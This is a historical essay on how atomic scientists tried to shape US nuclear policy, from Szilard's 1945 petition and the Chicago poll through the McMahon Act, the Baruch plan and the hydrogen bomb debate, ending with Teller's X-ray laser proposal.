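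Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, doubts that a harmless demonstration of the bomb would have made Japan surrender. Historians still argue over whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion of Manchuria did more to bring about the surrender, and if destroying two cities was not clearly enough, a demonstration probably wouldn't have been. He also thinks it would have been politically very hard to announce an apocalyptic weapon, hold it back on moral grounds and then drop it on a city. But lack of time was not a serious obstacle, since a third bomb would have been ready by about 18 August and the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November. Supporters of a demonstration could fairly say that if it failed, the United States would still have its other bombs and would at least have given a warning.

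The panel's members may have disagreed. A few days after Hiroshima, a friend of Lawrence's wrote that Lawrence had favored a demonstration and that the panel had argued about it for an hour. Lawrence replied on 17 August, two days after Japan's surrender, that the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes. He said Oppenheimer had pressed the argument that only destroying a city would convince anyone. Wellerstein is not sure he believes Lawrence's retraction, since the surrender had changed how people saw the bomb. Compton also remembered Lawrence as reluctant.

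Some also hoped that using the bomb would frighten governments into controlling it. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* puts the death toll from the bombs at between 150,000 and 220,000. International control did not follow, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Wellerstein has some sympathy for the view that it was better for the world to learn what these weapons do from small, crude ones, and even von Hippel and Yoshida concede that not using the bomb in 1945 might not have created as strong a taboo.

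Stalin did, however, give his own bomb project a much higher priority after Hiroshima and put his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of it. If Holloway is right, the attack sped up the Soviet bomb but did not cause it. Neither group of scientists had a reliable way to get the postwar agreement both said they wanted.

### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard began trying to reach the president in March 1945. Einstein wrote him another letter of introduction, which was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died. Szilard then tried Truman, whose staff sent him to see Byrnes in South Carolina at the end of May. He brought a memorandum about the danger that nuclear weapons would pose to American cities. By Szilard's account, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Eastern Europe and thought American possession of the bomb "would render the Russians more manageable". Szilard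 left thinking the world would be better off if he had become the American secretary of state and Byrnes a physicist in Hungary. Within days, Byrnes proposed that the Interim Committee recommend using the bomb on Japan.

After the Franck Report failed, Szilard turned to a petition. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out any use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed. Szilard sent copies to the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He admitted in the letter that the chance of changing anything might be small, but he wanted scientists "clearly and unmistakably on record" as opposing the bombings on moral grounds. Many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, he wrote, and the scientists could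 protest at far less risk.

Szilard never submitted that version. He rewrote it to get more signatures, and the text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is milder. It asks that the United States not use the bomb unless it has published detailed surrender terms and Japan has refused them. Even then, it asks Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed, including Eugene Wigner and many junior chemists and biologists. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed. The Army later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, suspects that officials used these lists to retaliate.

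Compton meanwhile asked Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the Met Lab, to find out what the staff thought. Section chiefs showed staff five options, and each person put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he had set out to poll. The vote took place on a Thursday in July, probably the 12th, four days before the first test.

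| How to use the new weapon in the war with Japan | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| A "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| An experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
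| A public experimental demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

What the poll shows depends almost entirely on what the 69 people who chose the most popular option meant by "military demonstration". Some may have pictured a bomb on a naval base or a thinly populated area, since the wording distinguishes it from "full use". But Compton had used the same phrase a month earlier for the bombing of a city. If the voters understood it his way, 61 percent of them accepted something like Hiroshima, whereas on the milder reading 85 percent wanted something less than an immediate full attack. The poll also left out the petition's main proposal, to publish surrender terms before using the bomb.

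### What reached Truman

Szilard sent his petition through the project's chain of command, from Compton to the Army. Officials stamped it secret, so the signers could not take it to the newspapers or Congress. Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Burr states that Truman, who had already left for Europe, never saw it, and the Army kept it classified for years after the war.

The Franck Report did a little better. Stimson's assistant George Harrison sent him a summary of its arguments on 26 June, though the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) leaves open whether Stimson ever read the report itself. But the Interim Committee had already sided with the scientific panel on 21 June and confirmed its own earlier advice. Rabinowitch later said the scientists had felt surrounded by a "soundproof wall". According to Wellerstein, nobody ever told Truman that a demonstration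 was an option.

Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative on the committee, changed his mind. On 27 June he wrote to Harrison that the United States should keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation" by giving Japan a preliminary warning. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard made this case to Truman in person. Barton Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

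There may have been little left of the decision to influence. Stimson's diary for 6 June suggests that Truman had already settled on using the bomb, five days before Franck's group finished writing. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real choice between diplomacy and war. Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the weapon, and Robert Norris calls it "a decision not to override previous plans". In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), his public defense of the bombings, Stimson wrote that the common objective throughout the war had been to build an atomic weapon first "and use it". If Bernstein and Norris are right, the panel, which repeated what the committee had recommended two weeks earlier, had little more effect on the bombing than the dissenters did.

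The panel and many of the dissenters agreed that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and this advice got further than the rest. The committee accepted it on 21 June, and according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, Stimson urged Truman on 3 July to tell Stalin that the bomb could become a force for peace under proper agreements. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not say it was atomic or bring up international control.

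## Going public: the scientists' movement and civilian control

In 1945 the scientists who opposed bombing a Japanese city argued their case in secret, through official channels, and lost. Some of them concluded that confidential advice was too easy to ignore. An official who set aside a secret memorandum faced no consequences, because the public didn't know the memorandum existed. After Hiroshima the scientists could talk about the bomb openly, and they could try to win votes in Congress, which had to decide who would run the plants that made it.

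The public was in awe of the scientists, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Alice Kimball Smith's history of their movement, *A peril and a hope* (1965), reports that they told people the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, there was no effective defense against it, and an arms race would probably destroy civilization. They liked to say that there was "no secret to be kept", much as the Franck Report had argued. They also expected secrecy to slow American research, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

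The public already partly agreed with the scientists. In surveys from September 1945, about 90 percent of Americans thought the country could not keep the secret of the atomic bomb for long, yet about 70 percent opposed sharing it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report these figures in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the early nuclear years and their lessons for governing AI.

### The May–Johnson bill

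In the last weeks of the war, Army lawyers drafted a bill on atomic energy with help from Bush and Conant. It reached Congress in October 1945 as the May–Johnson bill, with Truman's support. The bill gave the military a strong role and set penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking its security rules. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that General Groves assumed Congress would more or less accept it.

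The bill divided the scientists roughly by how close they were to power. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four members of the wartime scientific panel, found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge objected to it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they had tolerated military control of research during the war but expected to exchange results freely in peacetime, and they especially disliked the bill's penalties. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

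Instead, in November 1945 they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. In December the Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Between October and December, "some thirty-odd scientists" went to Washington, according to Jessica Wang's history *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), which Zaidi and Dafoe quote. The scientists gave interviews and speeches, wrote articles and went on the radio.

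The House Military Affairs Committee began reworking the bill under pressure from many protests, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a procedural maneuver to delay it in the Senate. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society.

This is better evidence of influence than anything from that summer. The Army, the president and the best-known scientists had all backed the bill, yet it stalled within two months. But the scientists had allies with motives of their own. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, saw a chance to make his name on atomic energy. He became chairman of a new Senate committee on the subject, held daily hearings and introduced a rival bill on 20 December.

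### What the scientists won and lost in the McMahon Act

Wellerstein says McMahon's first bill looked like the scientists' own work. It put civilians in charge, encouraged researchers to publish and had no secrecy provisions. *The Manhattan Project* notes that Groves complained that the bill's security was weak and the military's role too small. He also objected to requiring full-time commissioners, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. The scientists kept campaigning, and Wellerstein says Rabinowitch's request to publish the Franck Report was part of that effort.

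In February the press reported that Soviet spies in Canada had sought atomic secrets. The evidence came from Igor Gouzenko, a clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the story. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure and say the source may have been in the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves wasn't very worried about the spy ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. The public had no way of knowing this, and after the scandal Truman would not back civilian control.

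McMahon's committee changed the bill in April. It added the Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult on anything the liaison committee considered military. It also added the Restricted Data clause, which made nuclear weapons information secret from the start. In June the House added FBI investigations of everyone with access to such data, and a possible death sentence for disclosing it. Both provisions remained in the law that Truman signed on 1 August, which allowed execution only if a jury recommended it.

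The scientists won the point they cared about most, civilian control, and the AEC's civilian leaders served full time. *The President and the Bomb* reports that the AEC also kept physical custody of nearly all the bombs under Truman, and that the armed forces took over most of them only from Eisenhower's presidency onward. The Act directed the AEC to support research by universities and companies. It also let any atomic energy treaty override conflicting parts of the Act, which left room for the international control the scientists wanted.

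The scientists might have done better on secrecy, though, under the May–Johnson bill they had defeated. It would have let the commission set secrecy rules much as the Army and Navy did for their own documents. Wellerstein thinks the final Act was much worse on this point. Its drafters wanted the AEC to be able to release information but not to create new secrets, so they wrote the law to make everything secret from the start. They gave no thought to private researchers, because the government already controlled the whole field. The scientists hardly fought the clause. Wellerstein says their movement had lost some momentum by then, and they just wanted a law that did not put the military in charge.

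Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania soon showed what was wrong with the clause. They had worked on radar during the war and knew nothing secret about the bomb. In the fall of 1945 they tried to deduce its design from published papers and the government's official report. One chapter of their book described compressing a uranium core by implosion, the still-secret principle of the Nagasaki bomb. An official accused them of having seen classified reports, and one of them answered that "implosion" was in the dictionary.

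They agreed to cut the passage when Groves insisted, but 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript had already gone out. The new AEC had to consider whether to collect them as Restricted Data. The government could now treat the book as secret, even though it was good evidence that there was little secret to keep.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

Civilian control at home would not stop an arms race. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in January Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to work out an American position. Its leaders were his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They turned to a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer, who taught his colleagues the physics and drafted much of their report. He was an insider, and through the report he brought many of the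 movement's ideas to the State Department.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make fuel for reactors or explosives for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The report of March 1946 therefore proposed that nations give up the dangerous work altogether:

- A UN body called the Atomic Development Authority would own and run all uranium mining and refining and all production of fissionable material. It would also do the research on atomic explosives.
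- Nations could keep laboratories and power reactors. The Authority would license and inspect them and supply fuel that it had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs.
- The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries. If the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a great advantage.
- The United States would hand over its information, then its plants and finally its bombs, in stages.

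Under these rules, a country would break the agreement just by building its own enrichment plant, whatever it claimed the plant was for. That would give other countries some warning before it had a bomb.

One weak point of the plan was denaturing, which meant making uranium or plutonium unusable in bombs. Oppenheimer hoped to do this by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which chemists could not separate out. The report said that a country could still remove the isotope with a large technical effort. Other scientists, as well as Groves, soon called the idea impractical, and it never worked well enough to rely on. The plan also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs.

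### Baruch's changes and the failure at the United Nations

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The version he presented changed the plan in several ways. Private companies could do much of the mining and refining. Violators would be sure to face punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States kept its bombs.

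Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States at once and left other countries to rely on Stalin's promise to comply.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought Baruch's terms were unfair. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Wallace and others also thought the dispute over the veto was pointless, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. In July the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December ten countries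 voted for Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

On one view, the plan failed mainly because of its terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The opposing view is that Stalin would have refused any plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Wellerstein also doubts that any amount of good faith would have persuaded Stalin, and he thinks many of Baruch's changes reflected real problems with enforcement.

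Zaidi and Dafoe come close to this second view but spread the blame more widely, arguing that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown Soviet facilities to a country that could bomb them. Many American officials supported international control only weakly, partly because Groves had persuaded them that the Soviet Union was up to twenty years away from a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, although something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 might have.

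Their case is convincing on the main point. Softer terms might have removed a Soviet excuse, but Stalin opposed foreign inspectors and the United States would not disarm without them. Correctly predicting an arms race did not give the scientists a way to prevent one.

Zaidi and Dafoe still think the scientists mattered. Their status helped make a radical proposal official policy, and the most detailed plan could not have existed without a physicist. But they were often slow to react, and the spy scandal and Baruch's appointment both caught them unprepared. The historian Barton Bernstein adds that in 1946 they spent far more effort on civilian control at home than on examining the American plans for international control. The diplomat George Kennan met some of them that August and called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking the American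 delegate to withdraw from the talks.

### Investigations and the movement's decline

The law the scientists had campaigned for gave the FBI a reason to investigate any of them who needed a clearance, and Brookhaven National Laboratory required clearances even for some physicists who would do only unclassified work. Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, complained in his diary about what investigators reported as "derogatory information", such as a belief in collective bargaining or in the international control of atomic energy. International control had been the government's own policy in 1946.

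Many scientists lost or failed to get clearances without learning why. The Federation sent out a questionnaire about this, and officials worried that the answers would reveal who was doing secret work. The government eventually accepted many of the Federation's recommendations on clearance procedures.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* describes the files that Wang obtained on the group. Informers reported on its meetings, and the Navy sent one of its scientists, who went reluctantly, to join the San Francisco chapter. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner in the 1950s, asked whether the attorney general had considered putting the Federation on the list of subversive organizations. The FBI had investigated the Federation and found no sign that Communists controlled it.

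Some leaders tried to protect themselves by cooperating with the FBI. William Higinbotham, who ran the Federation's Washington office, secretly met its agents every week in a coffee shop and told them about an allied group that the FBI suspected of Communist ties. The source is the online *Notes for Chapter Nine* of the historian Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

Better-known scientists drew public attacks and government scrutiny. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Condon, a physicist, was director of the National Bureau of Standards and had advised McMahon's committee. That year the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under a law against private negotiations with foreign governments, because he had published an open letter to Stalin. The FBI opened an investigation of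 Einstein in 1950 and collected more than 1,500 pages on him. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance.

The Federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*, but membership later fell. According to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, Physics World's review of Wang's book, she argues that things could have gone differently, since scientists had real political influence just after the war. The movement was already losing energy in the spring of 1946, before most of the investigations began, so they can't explain the whole decline. But they did make dissent risky for anyone whose job required a clearance. According to the Federation's own account, scientists in the universities and the government laboratories began to split in these years into two cultures that differed in their politics and largely stopped talking to each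 other.

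## Scientists who argued for stronger weapons, from the hydrogen bomb to Star Wars

The scientists' movement of 1945 and 1946 hoped to prevent an arms race by agreement, but Edward Teller didn't think scientists could prevent one. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that physicists could at most delay it by some years. He also thought international control would be more stable if governments knew how destructive the weapons could become.

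Teller, Ernest Lawrence and their allies argued that physics is the same in Moscow as in California, so Soviet scientists would eventually find any weapon that could work, and Stalin would build it without asking his public. American restraint would only leave the Soviet Union with the weapon alone. They thought that building a weapon the Soviets never built would waste some money, while holding back as the Soviets went ahead might mean losing a war or having to give in to threats. Szilard had argued for precautions on much the same grounds in 1939. But in 1949 the precaution was itself a weapon, and might frighten the other side into building one too.

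Steven Shapin, reviewing Teller's *Memoirs* in the *London Review of Books*, writes that Teller "never saw a new type of nuclear weapon that he didn't like". That may be fair to Teller, but people with quite different temperaments accepted his argument, including a president who had just heard the opposing case.

### The General Advisory Committee's report on the Super

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about when most American atomic scientists had expected it to. The physicist Herbert York (1975) points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that many officials and members of Congress had forgotten the scientists' estimates or never heard them, and reacted as if the test were a great surprise.

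On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, told his colleagues in a memorandum that the time had come for "a quantum jump". He proposed committing as much talent and money to the Super as the first atomic bombs had taken, if necessary, according to the New York Review of Books, which quotes the memorandum. Lawrence and Luis Alvarez at Berkeley wanted the same thing, as did Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally in 1946 and now chaired the Joint Committee.

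The AEC asked the GAC for advice. Eight of the GAC's nine members met on 29 and 30 October (Glenn Seaborg was in Europe), and none endorsed a high-priority program.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a hydrogen bomb would need a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a still heavier form. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. Even so, the members thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical problems to support a moral objection. York replies that the estimate could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew in 1949.

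The majority expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a thousand times the energy gives about ten times the radius and a hundred times the area. Several smaller bombs can therefore do the same damage with less total energy, and the committee could not tell whether the Super would cost less per square mile destroyed. But a Super could devastate hundreds of square miles at once, and the obvious targets of that size were cities.

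Conant wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others signed. They warned that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and said it should never be produced. They accepted that the Soviets might build one anyway, but argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from trying. If the Soviets ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. By holding back, they wrote, the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

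Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex with harsher language and a more conditional policy. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because any country developing the weapon would have to test it, and others could probably detect the explosion. This cleverly avoided the problem of inspection, which had helped to defeat the Baruch plan.

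In the same report, the eight asked for more work on tactical atomic weapons, studies of new plants to make fissionable material, and a program to "boost" fission bombs with a small amount of fusion fuel. None of them was proposing disarmament. But they opposed the Super itself, not only a rush to build it. Oppenheimer conceded this under cross-examination in 1954, in an exchange that appears in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

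### The counter-lobby and Truman's decision

The AEC commissioners split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal (1949), the chairman, forwarded their joint memorandum to Truman on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. In his own statement, he warned that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, argued that a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and build the weapon if the talks failed, and Strauss supported the same course.

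The commissioners also told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Members of the Joint Committee had just come back enthusiastic from a visit to Berkeley and Los Alamos.

The most thorough reply to the GAC came from McMahon, in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He thought the opponents contradicted themselves by calling the Super a wholly new kind of weapon while saying that ordinary atomic bombs could counter it. By his figures, it would take about 143 fission bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

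This is not quite a contradiction, because a weapon can be uniquely terrible for cities and still add little against a country with few large ones, and McMahon himself gave Moscow's area as about 120 square miles. His better argument was that an attacker who dropped half a dozen Supers on industrial areas could save its fission bombs for air bases, and the victim might then have little left to retaliate with. The GAC's majority had assumed that the American stockpile would survive a first strike. In 1949 the Soviet Union had only just tested its first bomb, so the danger was some years away, but developing the Super would take years too.

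McMahon also saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and he cited the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo. He noticed that some of the Super's opponents, who had correctly predicted that the Soviets would soon have an atomic bomb, now thought a Soviet Super might be a decade away.

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States should not renounce a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would refrain on moral grounds, or that Moscow would believe an American promise to refrain. He also quoted the wartime scientific panel's June 1945 advice to the secretary of war, which was awkward for Oppenheimer. The panel had said that fusion weapons might be a thousand times as powerful as fission bombs, and had recommended working on them.

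Truman put the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who met him for only a few minutes on 31 January 1950. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that he had told the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

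A few days later the British government announced that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The news came too late to affect Truman's announcement, but it made the people who had pressed for the Super look farsighted.

### From the Classical Super to the Teller–Ulam design

Truman had ordered work on a weapon that nobody knew how to make. The design Teller had promoted since the war, later called the Classical Super, used a large fission bomb to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium. The heat was then supposed to spread fusion through a mass of pure deuterium, as a flame travels along a fuse.

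The scheme needed a great deal of tritium, which is expensive because reactors have to make it one neutron at a time. A neutron can produce one atom of either tritium or plutonium, and a plutonium atom weighs about eighty times as much, so making a kilogram of tritium meant giving up roughly eighty kilograms of plutonium. In 1950 Stanisław Ulam and a colleague calculated by hand that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller had expected. It also looked doubtful that the deuterium would keep burning, because it tended to lose heat faster than fusion supplied it. That August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) described it as "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense.

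Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using one bomb to compress another (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). A fission bomb at one end of a heavy case would squeeze a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other end. Nuclei in dense fuel collide much more often, so the fuel can burn before it cools or flies apart. Teller then proposed compressing the capsule with the bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave, since X-rays reach the capsule before the explosion destroys the device. The first full test, code-named Mike, yielded over ten megatons in November 1952. The device weighed about 80 tons, mostly because its liquid deuterium needed refrigeration, so no aircraft could have carried it.

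The new design changed Oppenheimer's mind about developing the weapon. He testified in 1954 that when physicists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards. He couldn't imagine the GAC's 1949 report having the same tone if its members had known then what they knew by early 1951. This is in tension with an annex to the report, which said the bomb should never be produced, whatever its technical merits. He still had some reservations. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he and Vannevar Bush urged Acheson to delay the Mike test, partly because the Soviets might learn a lot from its fallout.

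Teller blamed Oppenheimer for the years lost on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe answered that little time had been lost, since before 1951 the program was built around a design that didn't work. Bethe was right about the design, but Truman's order may have helped physicists find a better one. AEC spending on thermonuclear research rose from about $6 million in 1950 to $31 million in 1951. York notes that Teller and Ulam thought of the better design during the final calculations for a 1951 fusion experiment, which Los Alamos had added in response to the Soviet bomb.

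### What Soviet timing shows

The Soviets had been interested in a superbomb from the start. In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about one, among other subjects, according to Physics Today. Andrei Sakharov began working on a superbomb in 1948 and moved to the secret Soviet weapons laboratory in March 1950. So American restraint would have had to stop a program that already existed.

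In August 1953 the Soviets tested Sakharov's first design, the *Sloika* or "layer cake", which surrounded a fission core with alternating shells of uranium and fusion fuel. It yielded 400 kilotons, about twenty times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, but designers could not scale it up indefinitely. On 22 November 1955 the Soviets tested their first two-stage bomb, which yielded 1.6 megatons even though its designers had halved its power for the test.

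York used this record to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the GAC's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. The Soviets would still have tested the *Sloika* in 1953. By then the United States would have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb that it actually tested in November 1952. The *Sloika* test would have set off an American crash program, which would have had better computers and useful results from the booster experiments. York estimated that the United States would have had a multimegaton bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would have had one in 1955, as they actually did, at nearly the same time as the Americans. He thought they would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test they would not have known that a better design existed.

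That last estimate now looks too hopeful. Using Soviet documents that were secret when York wrote, Wellerstein and Geist find no sign that Soviet physicists had any insight into the American design. In a sketch from January 1954, Sakharov and a colleague drew an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a *Sloika* at the other. Soviet physicists may well have arrived at the two-stage bomb through their own efforts to get more power from the *Sloika*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, however, holds that American tests gave other countries essential information. Mike certainly gave the Soviets a reason to hurry. But if Wellerstein and Geist are right, the Soviets could have found the design without Mike, and York's worst case is the better estimate.

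Sakharov thought the GAC had misjudged Stalin. According to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he later believed that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for either a trick or stupidity, and would have exploited it either way. Few witnesses were better placed to judge, and his testimony badly weakens the hope of limiting war "by example". A pledge of the kind Fermi and Rabi wanted would probably have fared no better, at least while Stalin lived.

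But the GAC had a second argument, which did not depend on Soviet goodwill. Its members thought the United States could risk being wrong about the Soviets because it already had so many atomic bombs. York's worst case supports them, since deploying large numbers of a new weapon takes years after the first test and the United States had more production capacity. Holding off might have delayed the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, had taken over. York thought this had much less than an even chance of preventing the weapon but was worth a small risk. Although Teller's side predicted Soviet behavior better, the GAC probably had a better estimate of how much harm a wrong prediction would have done.

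### Livermore and the "clean bomb"

Teller left Los Alamos in 1951 after a quarrel over who would run the hydrogen bomb program, and began lobbying for a second weapons laboratory. He argued that Los Alamos was too cautious and that designers need competition as much as anyone else. Oppenheimer's GAC opposed the idea, mainly because a new laboratory would compete for scarce physicists. Teller went to the Air Force, which threatened to sponsor a laboratory of its own. The Pentagon was also pressing for a larger effort. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, then acting secretary of defense, wrote that recent progress was so significant that a National Security Council committee should reexamine the program. The AEC gave way, and Livermore opened in September 1952 with Lawrence's backing. Its first director was York, aged 30.

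Livermore's early record was poor. Its first two test devices fizzled in 1953, and so did its first hydrogen bomb the next year. Los Alamos, which Teller had called too slow, built the Mike device and the first American hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. But Teller's case for competition had some merit. At a Navy study in 1956, he promised a one-megaton warhead light enough for a submarine missile, a promise Los Alamos thought too ambitious. By 1960, Livermore had delivered a warhead with a little over half that yield.

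A new laboratory also needed tests, but by 1957 Eisenhower's negotiators were discussing a suspension of testing with the Soviets. The public objected mainly to fallout. On 24 June Strauss, who now chaired the AEC, brought Lawrence, Teller and their Livermore colleague Mark Mills to the White House. They told Eisenhower that several more years of testing would let them make hydrogen bombs almost free of fallout, and argued that stopping the tests would leave the world with dirty ones.

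This had a real basis in physics. Most of the fallout from a hydrogen bomb comes from splitting uranium, which produced about 80 percent of Mike's energy. Designers can make a "cleaner" bomb by replacing the outer layer of uranium with another material, but the bomb then loses much of its power for its weight, which gave the military little reason to want it. Sakharov calculated in 1958 that even a perfectly clean one-megaton explosion would cause about 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years, because its neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon.

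Two days after the meeting, Eisenhower repeated the scientists' claim to reporters and became more doubtful about a test ban. He had no permanent panel of scientists at the White House to check what Strauss's visitors told him. He set one up that November. With its help, he moved back towards stopping the tests the following year.

### The X-ray laser and Star Wars

Ronald Reagan met Teller in 1967, when he visited Livermore as the new governor of California. In September 1982 Teller went to the White House to ask for more money for a weapon the laboratory called Excalibur. Reagan already disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and other advisers were also urging him to build defenses, so Teller was not solely responsible for what followed. On 23 March 1983, with Teller among the invited guests, Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

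Excalibur was itself a nuclear weapon. Thin metal rods would surround a bomb in space, each pointing at a different missile. When the bomb exploded, its X-rays would strip electrons from the atoms in the rods and leave many of those atoms in an excited state. An X-ray passing along a rod would make excited atoms release identical X-rays in the same direction, so the X-rays would multiply and leave the end of the rod as a narrow beam. All this would have to happen in far less than a millionth of a second, before the explosion destroyed the rods.

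A treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, so Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood proposed keeping the lasers on submarines and launching them when Soviet missiles took off. That left only a few minutes to get the lasers high enough to hit the missiles. X-rays do not travel far through air, so a fast-burning missile might finish its powered flight before a beam could reach it.

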